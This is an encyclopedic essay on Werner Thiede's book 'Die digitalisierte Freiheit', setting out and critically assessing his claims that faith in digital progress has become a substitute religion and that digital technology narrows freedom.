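# Werner Thiede's "Die digitalisierte Freiheit" and the claim that digital progress has become a substitute religion

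## The author, the book and its setting

*Die digitalisierte Freiheit. Morgenröte einer technokratischen Ersatzreligion* ("Digitised Freedom: Dawn of a Technocratic Substitute Religion") is a 2013 book by the German Lutheran theologian Werner Thiede, with a second edition in 2014. It belongs to a long German tradition of religious and philosophical criticism of technology. Thiede argues that faith in progress, the belief that technical development improves human life and will keep doing so without limit, has taken over roles that religion used to fill. He also argues that digital technology narrows human freedom despite the promise of expanding it.

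A reader can accept the book's claim about religion without its claim about freedom, or the reverse. Someone may think that Silicon Valley promises salvation and also that smartphones have made people freer. An atheist may worry about surveillance but find the claim about religion irrelevant.

This account is based on the book's title, library records, reviews, and what Thiede published elsewhere between 2012 and 2023. The full text is hard to find online, and the account does not draw on the book's chapters, contents list or blurb. A sentence Thiede wrote in 2019 is good evidence of what he thought that year, but weaker evidence of what the book says.

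### Thiede and his writings

Thiede, born in 1955, is a retired pastor of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in Bavaria. Since 2007 he has also been an *außerplanmäßiger Professor* of systematic theology at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, according to the publisher's note to his later book *Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel* ("Digital Tower of Babel"). Universities give that title to scholars who have qualified for a chair and teach without holding one. Systematic theology works out what Christian doctrine claims and whether those claims are consistent.

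For most of his career, Thiede wrote about subjects other than digitalisation. RelBib's *Thiede, Werner 1955-*, an author entry in a bibliography for the study of religion, lists seven titles on Scientology, five on the Mormon Church, and four each on anthroposophy and near-death experiences. The study of such subjects is a recognised specialism in the German churches. The Protestant Centre for Religious and Ideological Issues (EZW), a church body, studies worldviews of every kind and publishes the journal *Materialdienst*. RelBib lists the EZW among Thiede's "related authors", and he has written for the journal, which shows that he collaborated with the EZW but not that he ever held a post there.

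Thiede's background explains a good deal about the book. He has spent decades asking what movements promise their followers and how they treat people who doubt, and he asks the same questions about the technology industry. The questions are useful, but a specialist in sects is also rather likely to see the industry as a sect, whether or not it is one.

Thiede came to write about technology late. His university's publication list, FAU's *apl. Prof. Dr. Werner Thiede*, includes a 2011 article on "greed for technology", a 2012 book against mobile telephony, and then *Die digitalisierte Freiheit*. He returned to the subject often after that. In 2014 he wrote a *Materialdienst* article, *Die "Digitalisierung aller Dinge" als totalitäre Gefahr* ("The 'Digitisation of All Things' as a Totalitarian Danger"), and a set of 25 theses for a pastors' journal. In 2015 he published another *Materialdienst*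 article, *Die Beschleunigungsgesellschaft* ("The Acceleration Society"), on the pace of digital life and its links with posthumanism, and the first edition of *Digitaler Turmbau zu Babel*. The book's expanded second edition, from 2021, closes with 95 theses, presumably in reference to Luther's.

Thiede later published pamphlets on the 5G mobile network and a survey of nearly sixty pages, *Digitalisierungsrisiken und Fortschrittsglaube* ("Risks of Digitisation and Faith in Progress", 2020), in a theological review journal. In the survey, he complains that government policy ignores many critical books.

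Two of the later texts are the most useful for reconstructing the argument. One is a guest lecture that Thiede gave in February 2019 at a theological college in Giessen, published that year as *Von der Fortschrittsambivalenz zur digitalen Fortschrittsfalle* ("From the Ambivalence of Progress to the Digital Progress Trap"). The other is a long essay, *Im Namen des Fortschritts* ("In the Name of Progress", 2023). The lecture helps because Thiede refers his audience to *Die digitalisierte Freiheit* in it, next to a journalist's remark that technology, globalisation and progress now threaten the growth of freedom and prosperity that they once made possible. So in 2019 Thiede connected the book with freedom at least as much as with religion.

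### The editions

LIT Verlag published the book as volume 29 of its series "Zeitdiagnosen" ("Diagnoses of the Times"). The library record for *Die digitalisierte Freiheit* (2014) lists the second edition as revised and updated but doesn't specify the changes. The book has 258 pages, with the bibliography on pages 181 to 186. The roughly seventy pages after it are probably endnotes, given how heavily Thiede annotates everything else.

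The catalogue subject headings are the closest thing to an outside description of the book's contents. They include freedom, political ethics, theological ethics, virtual reality and "quasi-religion", which fit the two halves of the thesis. Another heading, environmental consciousness, seems out of place without knowledge of Thiede's previous book.

### The title, word by word

The past participle *digitalisiert* in the title implies that freedom has already been digitized, but the title leaves open how much of it remains.

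*Morgenröte* is the red sky before sunrise. Nietzsche used the word as a book title in 1881, and the mystic Jakob Böhme had used it long before. Thiede has written about both men, but an allusion to either is only a guess. The word places the new religion at its very beginning in 2013. The subtitle of the 2014 theses makes the same point. A library list, Evangelische Kirche der Pfalz's *Themenheft 70 Digitalisierung*, gives it as "25 theses on the technicist substitute religion of tomorrow". This timing makes Thiede's claim harder to refute, because a defender can say that any missing feature of religion has not developed yet.

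Thiede uses *technokratisch* for an ideology that lets technical feasibility decide how people live. It is the word in the title most likely to mislead, because technocracy commonly means rule by technical experts, such as engineers or economists, in place of elected politicians. The theses of 2014 are slight evidence that the title already had Thiede's sense, because they put "technicist", which doesn't refer to experts, in front of the same noun. In the 2019 lecture, Thiede calls modern technocracy a thoroughly secular ideology whose pious postulate is that larger opportunities justify larger risks. He says the basic law behind it is that what can be made will be made. In this sense, a country run by elected lawyers may be a technocracy, and an expert panel that forbids a device as a precaution is working against technocracy.

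By 2023, Thiede was using "technocracy" in a third sense, to mean rule by the machines themselves. Writing about artificial intelligence, he described machines that gain autonomy and so establish a technocracy whose outcome is entirely uncertain. There is no good reason to read this sense back into the 2013 title.

*Ersatzreligion* means substitute religion, a secular belief or practice said to serve the functions of religion, such as giving hope, meaning and a promise of salvation. In German, *Ersatz* often suggests a poor substitute. Calling a belief an *Ersatzreligion* therefore implies both that it does what religion does and that it does it badly. A sociologist could accept the first claim without taking a position on the second. In the 2019 lecture, Thiede sees a digital "civil religion" emerging and says he calls it an *Ersatzreligion* because its foundation is secular.

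A worldview (*Weltanschauung*) is a comprehensive view of the world and of human purpose, religious or secular. The term is broader than "substitute religion", and Thiede applies it to digitisation too, most openly in a 2019 pamphlet called *Digitalisierung als Weltanschauung*. In *Tolle Welt oder Horrorwelt?* (2019) ("Great World or Horror World?"), a promotional interview about the pamphlet, its publisher Peter Rath-Sangkhakorn presents Thiede as an expert on worldviews. The two labels can conflict. According to the 2019 lecture, a technology that reduces everything to the countable amounts to a nihilistic worldview. But a substitute religion gives people something to hope for, and nihilism holds that there is nothing to hope for. Thiede can consistently use both labels only if the hope is empty, and the lecture does call the digital revolution's promises of salvation hollow. That is a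 theological judgement, though, and people who hold this hope would not recognise themselves as nihilists.

### From mobile phones to Snowden

Thiede published *Mythos Mobilfunk* ("The Myth of Mobile Telephony") in 2012. Its subtitle, *Kritik der strahlenden Vernunft*, plays on Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*, with *strahlend* meaning both "radiant" and "giving off radiation". The myth of the title combines enchantment with the devices and disinformation about their dangers. The book already contains, in brief, both halves of the thesis of *Die digitalisierte Freiheit*. Thiede cites the Catholic writer Klemens Brockmöller, who had argued half a century earlier that technology replaces magic, and so religion, for modern people. In the next chapter, Thiede starts from the slogan that mobile telephony makes people free and asks what has become of human autonomy.

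Thiede discusses radiation throughout the book, and this is its weakest part. He quotes a radiologist who held that electromagnetic waves do the same damage as radioactivity. Radioactive radiation injures cells by breaking chemical bonds, and radio waves carry too little energy to do that. The World Health Organization's 2011 classification, which Thiede also mentions, was far more cautious than the radiologist and called mobile phone use "possibly carcinogenic". The book's claims about religion and freedom do not depend on its claims about radiation. But Thiede presents them together, as he does in his later broadcasts and lectures, and a reader who knows the physics may well trust the rest less than it deserves.

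The Snowden affair followed in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, first went public in the *Guardian*, as Riedmair and Simon recall in *Willkommen im digitalen Zeitalter* ("Welcome to the Digital Age"). His documents showed that intelligence services were collecting communications data on an enormous scale. By November Beckedahl and Meister (2013) had edited *Überwachtes Netz* ("The Surveilled Net"), a German collection whose subtitle refers to the greatest surveillance scandal in history.

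It is unclear whether Thiede wrote the first edition before or after the Snowden disclosures, because FAU dates it to 2013 without giving a month. The second edition certainly came after them. An update made in the months that followed probably mentions Snowden, but the record describes the edition only as "revised and updated".

Complaints about lost privacy predate Snowden's 2013 disclosures, so it matters less whether Thiede finished the book before them. Mathias Döpfner, head of the media company Axel Springer, wrote in 2011 that data protection and privacy had in effect ceased to exist. Thiede quotes that line in a radio talk, *Digitale Revolution und Kirche* (2015) ("Digital Revolution and Church"), next to a passage from the journalist Glenn Greenwald's book on the Snowden case. A text finished in early 2013 could have said everything Döpfner said about companies, but it could not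 have cited Snowden's documents on what governments were doing. The loss of privacy was an established theme in Thiede's writing by 2014 at the latest, when *Materialdienst* published an article of his that librarians filed under surveillance and the internet of things.

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, and Jared Cohen, who ran the company's think tank, published the optimistic *The New Digital Age* (in German *Die Vernetzung der Welt*) in 2013, the year of the Snowden disclosures. In his 2023 essay, Thiede compares the book with the declaration by the liberal politician and pastor Friedrich Naumann, some 130 years earlier, that God wants technical progress and the machine. According to Thiede, Schmidt assumes that people are fundamentally good. Thiede counters with the Christian doctrine of sin and Kant's thesis that humans have a propensity to evil.

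This disagreement is more about people than technology. A tool that gives everyone more power is welcome if people are basically good, but if they are not, it matters a great deal who gets the power and who can check its use. Non-Christians can also hold this less hopeful view of people, though, and liberal constitutions have long been based on something like it.

### The older critics

Thiede knows that the dispute over technical progress is old. His 2019 lecture opens with an 1886 speech in which the industrialist Werner von Siemens promised that science would make humanity better and happier. Siemens was answering critics who had asked whether machines would widen inequality, take away work and leave the workers less free. Thiede then presents a series of people who he thinks foresaw today's problems.

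Thiede discusses Martin Heidegger most briefly. He credits him with seeing in 1958 that the modern technical *Gestell* could threaten human beings in their essence, as the hectic pace of technology entered every part of life. *Gestell*, usually translated "enframing", is Heidegger's word for a way of encountering the world in which everything, including people, appears as stock to be ordered and used. On this view the danger lies in this attitude and would remain even if every machine worked perfectly. Thiede adopts the warning but does not need Heidegger's metaphysics, and unlike Heidegger he grounds human worth in the Bible.

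Hanns Lilje, a Lutheran bishop, is much closer to Thiede. In *Kirche und Welt* ("Church and World"), published in 1956, Lilje denied that technology is neutral. He argued that technical processes directly affect how people live together and that technical development is almost uncannily inevitable. By the "demonic" possibilities of technology he meant that an originally good purpose turns into its opposite. An ever larger apparatus, including bureaucracy, then begins to dominate life. Lilje thought much depended on whether faith would enable people to recognise this and arrive at a new ethos. Thiede finds these words almost prophetic, and they shape his own argument that a technology meant to free people ends up confining them. Helmut Thielicke, another Protestant theologian, had argued in 1955, in a passage Thiede quotes in the 2023 essay, that because technology advances, people wrongly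 come to believe that human beings advance too.

The philosopher Georg Picht comes nearest to the book's subtitle in *Mut zur Utopie* ("Courage for Utopia", 1969). He observed that when anyone doubts the rule that whatever can be made should be made, most natural scientists react "as believers react to a blasphemy". That sentence combines technocracy in Thiede's sense with the comparison to religion. Picht's comparison is narrower than Thiede's, however, because it describes only how a profession responds to criticism. Many people defend a political party or football club in the same way, and nobody takes that for a religion. Picht also had a political worry, that a science which rules the world through industry is controlled neither by the public nor by itself.

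By 1976 the theologian Erhard Ratz was complaining that most citizens, even politically alert ones, experience technological progress as a law of nature. Thiede concludes from such warnings that people could have known half a century ago where things were heading, and that the so-called cultural pessimists were wise. His list does show that his concerns are more than a reaction to the smartphone. But it is weak evidence of foresight, because it includes the warnings that seem to fit and leaves out those that failed. Siemens's critics feared for the workers' jobs and liberty, but over the following century German workers gained shorter hours, far higher wages and the right to elect works councils.

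German pastors had met "technocratic" as a term of theological criticism two years before it appeared in the subtitle of Thiede's book. In June 2011 the theologian Michael Trowitzsch published a three-page essay, *Die technokratische Puppe* ("The Technocratic Doll"), in *Deutsches Pfarrerblatt*, a journal for Protestant clergy. Its subtitle was "a theological objection", and the catalogue lists it under technical progress and scepticism. Whether Thiede took anything from it is unknown.

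## How faith in digital progress becomes a substitute religion

Two articles from 2014 are the closest to the book. Evangelische Kirche der Pfalz lists the 25 theses under the main title *Die digitale Revolution frisst ihre Kinder* ("The Digital Revolution Devours Its Children"). The title adapts an old saying about the French Revolution, which sent many of its own leaders to the guillotine. In these theses, which fill three pages in *Pfälzisches Pfarrerblatt*, Thiede announced tomorrow's substitute religion to pastors. He was more cautious in the eleven-page EZW article, *Die "Digitalisierung aller Dinge" als totalitäre Gefahr*, written for readers who study worldviews. In the subtitle he asks whether the digital revolution is becoming a challenge at the level of worldviews.

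Thiede sets out the steps that lead to this conclusion most clearly in his Giessen lecture of February 2019, but some of them probably date back to the book. In the lecture's passage on digital immortality, the hope of surviving death by transferring one's mind to a computer, he cites magazine articles from 2013 and websites he visited between September 2012 and March 2013. He was evidently collecting this material around the time he wrote the book, so he very probably used it there. The other steps can be dated safely only to 2019.

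### From the kingdom of God to endless progress

Thiede's argument starts with the biblical view of history, which he says contains no steady improvement. History rises and falls, God repeatedly intervenes to raise it, and its earthly course ends in catastrophe. According to Thiede, continuous progress is an idea of the modern age, which turned the time of salvation that the church expected from God into a secular future. He relies here on the philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in *Weltgeschichte und Heilsgeschehen* (1953), the German version of his *Meaning in History*, that modern philosophies of history are secularised eschatology, the Christian doctrine of the last things. In Marx, for example, the classless society replaces the kingdom of God, and the proletariat takes the role of the chosen people.

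Hans Blumenberg gave the best-known reply in *Die Legitimität der Neuzeit* ("The Legitimacy of the Modern Age", 1966). He was answering Löwith, and he died in 1996, long before Thiede wrote about digital technology. Blumenberg pointed out that in eschatology an event breaks into history from outside and ends it, while a believer in progress extrapolates from something already going on inside history. He also traced the idea of progress to people who were not converting a Christian doctrine into a secular one. Astronomers needed observations from more than one lifetime, so they had to think of knowledge as something that generations build up together. Writers quarrelled over whether the moderns could equal the ancients.

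Blumenberg's objection weakens the first step of Thiede's argument, but Thiede could respond by drawing on Blumenberg's own account of progress. Blumenberg thought that Christianity had raised questions about the meaning of history as a whole, and that modern people felt obliged to answer them after the Christian answers had lost their hold. In his view, they stretched a modest idea of progress to provide new answers. Thiede could accept this and still say that progress now does a job that religion once did, but he would have to give up the suggestion that the idea of progress was wrongly taken from Christianity.

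Thiede would lose little by giving up Löwith's account of where the idea of progress came from, because an idea's origin doesn't show how it works now. Chemistry descends in part from alchemy, but chemists don't practice alchemy. Even if Löwith was right, someone would still have to show that the idea of progress works like a religion among people who use computers today.

The second step concerns infinity. Thiede takes from the physicist and philosopher Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker the idea that modern science and technology transfer "a predicate of God to the world". He finds the idea of infinite progress in Hobbes, Leibniz and Christian Wolff, who by his account saw the highest good as progress towards ever further goals, and later in Schlegel and Schelling. He cites a Wikipedia article for this history. He states the conclusion most bluntly in the 2019 interview with Rath-Sangkhakorn,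 where he divides society into the technology-mad, who indulge in infinite progress, and the level-headed, who remember that infinity belongs to God.

Thiede thinks believers in progress miscalculate by assuming that it can continue forever in a world where everything is finite. He is right about anyone who believes in literally infinite progress, but most people who expect technology to keep improving hold the weaker belief that no end is in sight. They can believe this and still accept that the sun will burn out in several billion years. This weaker belief also doesn't attribute any property of God to the world.

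Blumenberg also saw an advantage in progress without an end. If history had a final goal within human reach, people who claimed to know it could use everyone else as a means to it. Because endless progress has no such goal, Blumenberg thought the idea removed a common excuse for totalitarian control, whereas Thiede expects it to encourage such control.

### Trust and heresy

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson used the term "basic trust" for the confidence that an infant gains from reliable care and carries into later life. Thiede says that people traditionally expressed this trust as faith in God but now place it in technology, especially digital technology, and expect science and engineering to solve every future problem.

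Thiede distinguishes between optimism based on experience and optimism on principle, a distinction worth keeping even if the rest of his argument fails. An airline passenger who boards because few planes crash has the first kind, and would take the train if the figures got bad enough. Someone with the second kind would find a reason to keep trusting the technology whatever happened. Only the second kind is much like religious faith, and finding it requires looking at what people do when a technology disappoints them, whereas Thiede mostly looks at what they say beforehand.

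Thiede infers that people who are optimistic about digital progress on principle must treat anyone who predicts disaster as a heretic or an apostate, because they believe progress cannot fail. As evidence of the general attitude, he quotes a campaign slogan of the liberal party FDP, "Digitalisation first, concerns second", and Dorothee Bär, the minister responsible for digital policy, who said she was fed up with people who always raise concerns. Both remarks express impatience, and politicians talk the same way about people who object to a bypass. Thiede's other examples count against his inference. He reports that 116 business leaders asked the United Nations in 2017 to ban autonomous weapons, and that one of them, Elon Musk, reportedly said of artificial intelligence that "we are summoning the devil". Musk went on running Tesla, and few churches have been that tolerant of heretics.

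### Digital immortality

Thiede's main example is the promise to defeat death. He appeals to Kant, who held that people can reach the highest good only through endless progress, and that practical reason must therefore postulate immortality. Thiede concludes that faith in infinite technical progress implies the hope that high technology will conquer death.

The inference doesn't work because Kant was writing about the moral progress of each person, which can be endless only if that person lives forever. Technical progress passes from one generation to the next, so an engineer can expect chips to keep getting faster forever without expecting to be immortal.

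Thiede's better explanation is psychological. People who control more and more of their surroundings find it hard to bear that they cannot control death. At first they avoid the subject, and then they try to defeat death with machines. He draws on Freud, who thought that the unconscious does not believe in its own death, and on Ernest Becker, who traced all culture to the fear of dying. This may well be true of researchers who say they want to abolish death. But if Becker is right about all culture, the fear of death also underlies Christianity, and Thiede cannot use the theory to discredit hope in technology while exempting Christian hope.

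The technical proposal is to capture a mind digitally, store it after the body dies and perhaps let it rise again as an avatar. Thiede says that the prophets of Silicon Valley promise this to those who can afford it, and that in 2019 they expected to need about 25 more years. His best evidence comes from the computer scientist and author Jaron Lanier, who writes that it is not unusual for him to run into a friend at a café, a sober and serious scientist, who is working on making people immortal. Scholars of religion had taken up the subject well before Thiede's book. Krüger (2019), *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit* ("Virtuality and Immortality"), which Thiede cites in its first edition of 2004, examines God, evolution and the singularity in post- and transhumanism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans, while posthumanists are more willing to leave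 the human being behind altogether.

Before his main objections, Thiede quotes the neurologist Todd Feinberg's prediction that humanity will never credit even the most advanced computer with consciousness. Thiede's own 2023 essay contains counterexamples. He reports there that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson thought in 2017 that AI had long since developed some kind of consciousness, and that Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee, believed an AI could have a soul. Thiede replies that Lemoine fell for a good simulation. Lemoine may have been fooled, but his belief still counts against Feinberg's prediction, which was about what people would believe.

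#### Is a copy the same person?

Thiede objects that even if the transfer worked, the result would still be a simulation, a "replica" of the person. He credits the point to the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, who made it about sixty years earlier in "The Resurrection Machine".

The objection is easiest to see if the machine copies people without killing them. Anna walks out of the laboratory, and a program with all her memories starts up on a server. If she has a fatal heart attack on the way home, the program does not seem to have saved her. Yet the program would have been the same if she had died during the scan, so it seems it would not have saved her then either.

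Many philosophers resist this conclusion. On the psychological-continuity view, which goes back to John Locke, a person survives as long as a chain of memories, intentions and character traits continues, with earlier states causing later ones. The body matters only because it has sustained that chain so far. Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that a copy living alongside the original is a different person, but argued that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, the program is a replica of Anna, but if her memories and plans continue in it, she has nearly everything that makes ordinary survival worth wanting.

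To answer Parfit, Thiede also needs the premise that no program can have a mind. He defends it in 2023 with Leibniz's mill, a thought experiment in which a thinking machine is enlarged until a visitor can walk into it as into a windmill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but nothing that explains perception. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would also see only cells exchanging chemicals and electrical signals. Leibniz readily accepted that no material thing, including a brain, can explain perception. Thiede can accept this too because he also believes in a soul, but a reader who thinks that brains produce minds has no reason to agree.

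Christian hope also faces a replica problem. If God gives Anna a new body and her memories on the last day, something has to make the new person Anna. Thiede can say that her soul has lasted in the meantime, since in his 2015 broadcast he describes the soul, in the religious sense, as something whose depth extends beyond earthly life. Many Protestant theologians of the twentieth century taught instead that the whole person dies and that God creates the person anew. On their view, God does roughly what the laboratory offered to do, so they have to explain why God's creation is Anna while the laboratory's is a copy. They usually appeal to God's faithfulness to the person who died, which is an answer only for people who already believe in God.

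#### The end of the universe

Thiede's second objection is that every computer is part of the physical world, and the earth, the galaxy and probably the universe will come to an end. This objection does not depend on a theory of the mind. Thiede already argued on the radio in 2015 that no digital technology can save the soul if even galaxies perish.

The physicist Frank Tipler, whose *The Physics of Immortality* Thiede mentions in a footnote, proposed that computers in the far future would resurrect the dead virtually. He thought that a collapsing universe could supply enough energy for infinitely many computations before the end, so that its inhabitants would experience endless time. His proposal depends on that collapse, which looks unlikely because astronomers have found since 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

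Thiede is right that digital immortality, taken literally, is almost certainly impossible. But a person may want to live ten thousand years without wanting eternity, and the objection does not show that this is foolish. It also complicates the larger thesis that digital progress has become a substitute religion, because if technology can offer at most a very long life, a modest enthusiast is hoping for something closer to medicine than to salvation.

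#### Gift or achievement

Thiede's deeper objection is to the idea that people can save themselves. In the lecture, he says that any real victory over death could come only from God, and that people can believe in resurrection and hope for it only as God's gift. He tells Rath-Sangkhakorn that the gospel is good news because it frees people from the compulsion to redeem themselves. In 2023 he adds that Christian theology also hopes for human deification, but as a gift of grace, and he calls transhumanism a half-baked fiction "of unbelief and impatience".

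Thiede applies to engineering the Lutheran doctrine of justification, which teaches that God accepts imperfect people as a gift and not for what they achieve. He objects to engineers who try to build salvation, much as Luther objected to Christians who tried to earn it by good works. This is why "self-redemption" is such a serious charge for him. The charge will not trouble an atheist, who thinks that only humans could save humanity.

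### Religion, resemblance or sales talk

Whether faith in digital progress is a religion depends partly on how religion is defined. Substantive definitions identify a religion by its content, as in the anthropologist Edward Tylor's 1871 definition, "belief in Spiritual Beings". Functional definitions identify it by what its beliefs and practices do for people, such as giving their lives meaning or binding them into a community. In the 1960s, the sociologist Thomas Luckmann defined religion so broadly that a person's private search for self-fulfilment could qualify.

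Digital progress is not a religion by Tylor's definition, and Thiede agrees. In his 2023 essay, he writes that the deification transhumanists seek has nothing to do with genuine religiosity, since their "beyond" lies entirely within this world. Under a functional definition, the hope of being uploaded may count as a religion for the few people who live by it, because it gives them a way of facing death and a purpose to work for. Most smartphone owners, however, share no creed, attend no services and do not regard one another as fellow believers.

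The term *Ersatzreligion* uses a functional definition of religion to call faith in digital progress a religion, and a substantive one to call it a substitute. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis easy to defend. A broad enough functional definition also covers nationalism and fitness training, and then the label no longer identifies anything special about computers.

Thiede's evidence best supports the narrower claim that some enthusiasts describe digital progress in religious terms, and he sometimes supplies those terms himself. For example, in a 2015 article on the acceleration society for EZW's *Materialdienst*, he writes that digital revolutionaries see something downright "messianic" in the digital superman, a human merged with machines. He puts "messianic" in quotation marks but does not name anyone who used it.

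When enthusiasts talk like this, money is often enough to explain it. Thiede quotes the Swiss philosopher Eduard Kaeser as saying that research projects are often promoted with extravagant promises. In his 2020 survey of the literature, Thiede himself says that it is mainly industry and the economy that promote and determine the "frightfully naïve" belief in progress. A company that promises to change the world may be more interested in finding customers than believers. But a salesman can believe his own pitch, and buyers may take it more seriously than he does. To tell faith from marketing, one would have to know what people do when their belief requires sacrifice.

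If digital progress substitutes for God, people who have kept their faith should need it less. Other things being equal, committed churchgoers should then trust technology less than people without a religion, and a finding that they don't would count against the thesis. The lecture contains no such comparison. Thiede does say that optimism on principle is especially common in liberal Protestant theology, which he thinks again dominates Germany's theological faculties. But theologians who trust both God and digitisation have added a second faith to the first, which fits badly with the word "substitute" unless Thiede can show that their faith in God has become hollow.

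The thesis would also be weaker if few people held the faith. Thiede mentions in a footnote that psychologists in Würzburg and Linz evaluated the Eurobarometer, a regular survey for the European Commission, and found attitudes to robots less favourable than in 2012. A majority had welcomed the development then, but sceptics had since become more numerous, above all in Germany. The survey was about robots, especially at work, and does not measure hopes for digital technology in general, but the finding is still unexpected in a lecture about a rising substitute religion.

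Faith in progress should outlast disappointment if it rests on principle. Yet in 2023, Thiede writes that the naive faith revived by the digital revolution is breaking in many places, and that people are replacing their lost hopes with conspiracy myths. This does not refute him, because religious believers also lose their faith. But people would also give up an ordinary expectation that turned out to be wrong.

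The hope of digital immortality does resemble a religious hope: it responds to the fear of death, it offers a transformed existence, and some of its adherents organise their working lives around it. Thiede shows much less resemblance among the wider public, mainly a habit of expecting technical solutions.

### Civil religion, worldview and the Golden Calf

In 2019 Thiede recast the thesis in two ways, both of which apply to far more people than the few who hope to be uploaded. One was the "digital civil religion" of the lecture, which he introduces as the new form of basic trust. The adherents he has in mind include the EKD, which trusts in God's guidance "in the digital society".

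Earlier uses of the term "civil religion" do not quite fit Thiede's argument. Rousseau used it for a small set of beliefs that citizens need to live together. The sociologist Robert Bellah applied it in 1967 to the United States, where presidents call on God at their inaugurations without naming a church. Bellah's civil religion exists alongside the churches and borrows from them. If digitisation were a civil religion in this sense, Protestants who believe in both would be easy to explain, but digitisation would not be a substitute religion.

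The other recasting is the 85-page booklet *Digitalisierung als Weltanschauung* ("Digitisation as a Worldview"). The publisher's announcement with the interview by Rath-Sangkhakorn lists its chapter titles, which label digitisation an ideology, a revolution, a totalitarianism and a "new religion", each with a question mark. The announcement's wording is much more careful than the 2013 subtitle. It describes a drive for total digitisation with "quasi-religious" traits and an ideology that "sometimes even" takes on traits of a substitute religion.

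Thiede uses the 5G mobile network to explain in the interview what he means by a worldview. In his view, the people introducing it reason from different values and are not simply irrational. They treat technical progress as absolute and human health and dignity as things that may be put at risk. People can rank progress too high for worldly reasons, without hoping for salvation, so this version of the thesis is easier to defend than the religious one and makes the religious comparison less necessary.

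The comparison with religion becomes weak when Thiede and his publisher apply it to infrastructure in the interview. Rath-Sangkhakorn opens by saying that some leading newspapers praise 5G like a redeeming power. One of his two examples is a journalist's remark that people will benefit from networked sensors for electricity, water and smoke. Thiede says that the advantages of 5G seem almost magical, but then says that they amount to luxury, such as self-driving cars and automatic household equipment, which most people can want without worshipping.

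By 2023 artificial intelligence had become the main object of the supposed devotion. Thiede acknowledges its benefits in medicine and administration, but complains that people fascinated by "the Golden Calf named AI" hardly care about the obvious risks. In Exodus, the Israelites make the calf out of their own jewellery and then bow down to it, which suits Thiede's old complaint that people worship what they have made. The image fits less well with his warning in the same essay that AI might gain supreme power over the planet, because the biblical calf never does anything and Moses grinds it to powder.

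Thiede ends his argument about AI by conceding that the final victory of God's kingdom is a matter of faith, and adds that one can at most believe in the goodness and future of AI as well. But unlike the coming of God's kingdom, many beliefs about AI can be tested within a few years, by checking whether a system diagnoses illnesses correctly or obeys its operators.

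## How digital technology is said to narrow freedom

Thiede uses "freedom" in three senses and seldom says which he means. The first is political liberty, the room that the state and other powerful organisations leave people to decide for themselves. He meant this when he told Rath-Sangkhakorn in 2019 that civil freedom of choice was melting away month by month. The second is inner freedom, a state of mind. In his 2015 broadcast, he said that people who know they are under constant observation become afraid and inwardly unfree. The third is Christian freedom, which is a gift. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that only God can give "true freedom".

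A person can have one of these without the others. Luther argued in *On the Freedom of a Christian* (1520) that nothing outward can make the soul free or unfree, so a believer in a dungeon still has Christian freedom. If he was right, a smartphone cannot take that freedom away. It can only tempt people to look for hope elsewhere, as Thiede puts it in the broadcast. Other Protestants draw confidence from the same doctrine. A reader published by the EKD (2019), the federation of Germany's regional Protestant churches, quotes a synod's 2014 declaration that Christians can shape digital change "in Christian freedom".

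Thiede mixes the three senses most in his 2023 essay, subtitled "How the Digital Transformation Hollows Out Our Freedom". He opens with Germany's heating law of that year, which restricts the choice of a new boiler and has little to do with computers. He then objects that nobody can say who would be left to enjoy the greater freedom that transhumanism promises. That is a fair question about personal identity, but it is unrelated to whether the police may read someone's messages. A few pages later, he cites a federal agency's warning about hackers and a gloomy line from the economist Shoshana Zuboff. He concludes from these that civil liberty is eroding too, but hackers can do enormous damage without anyone losing a civil liberty.

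Thiede's argument for connecting the senses of freedom draws on the theologian Ernst Troeltsch, who warned a century ago that people who give up the "religious-metaphysical principle" may lose freedom and personality just when they boast of them most loudly. On this view, political liberty depends on a belief that each person has a soul and answers to God. But Sweden and the Czech Republic are among the least religious countries in Europe, and both have free elections and independent courts. Thiede could reply that these countries still benefit from their Christian past, but he would then have to say how long that benefit lasts.

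### From network to net

In the third part of his 2019 lecture, Thiede lists three areas in which progress becomes a trap: surveillance, the 5G mobile network and military artificial intelligence. Only surveillance is mainly about freedom, while the military worry is about survival. Thiede recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who averted a nuclear war in September 1983, and asks what happens when such a decision no longer involves a human heart. More than 75 countries discussed a ban on autonomous weapons in Geneva in August 2018 but reached no agreement. The concern is serious, but Thiede weakens it by repeating a rumour from the website pravda-tv.com that the US military is secretly building an armed computer system called SkyNet, the name of the villain in the *Terminator* films.

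Thiede's argument about surveillance starts from a pun in which networking (*Vernetzung*) becomes a net for catching people (*Fangnetz*). A phone company has to know where a phone is to connect a call, so it can also record where the phone's owner goes. Companies keep such records because they can use them to sell advertising, and intelligence services want the records once they exist. Thiede cites a February 2019 magazine report that 17,000 Android apps were monitoring users without permission.

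Observation can change behaviour even if nobody acts on what they see. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in its 1983 judgment on the national census that people who are unsure whether someone is recording their unusual behaviour will try not to stand out, and may stay away from a meeting or a citizens' initiative. Some evidence supports this. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped abruptly after the Snowden disclosures.

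Yet many people post their holidays and opinions online without apparent fear. Thiede answers in the broadcast that people who claim to have nothing to hide are deceiving themselves about their need for intimacy. This amounts to saying that people who seem unworried are secretly afraid, and his argument doesn't need it. A government can use old data against people who never worried about it, so they can lose political liberty while their inner freedom is intact.

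### When refusing stops being practical

Thiede quotes the motto of the 1933 world's fair in Chicago, roughly "Science finds, industry applies, man conforms". He argues that scientists and industrialists are human beings too, so the motto hides the fact that some people are making others conform through enticement, seduction, deception and compulsion. He thinks development starts to go wrong when technology stops relieving practical hardship and starts providing luxuries.

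People are often forced to use a digital service without anyone having intended it. A railway may offer tickets by app, for example, and most passengers may prefer it. The ticket counter then becomes expensive to run for the few who still use it, so the railway closes it and everyone has to use the app. Deutsche Bahn stopped issuing most of its discount cards in plastic in 2024. Such changes can be reversed, however. In July 2025 a higher regional court in Frankfurt ruled that the company may not demand an e-mail address or mobile number from everyone who wants its cheapest tickets.

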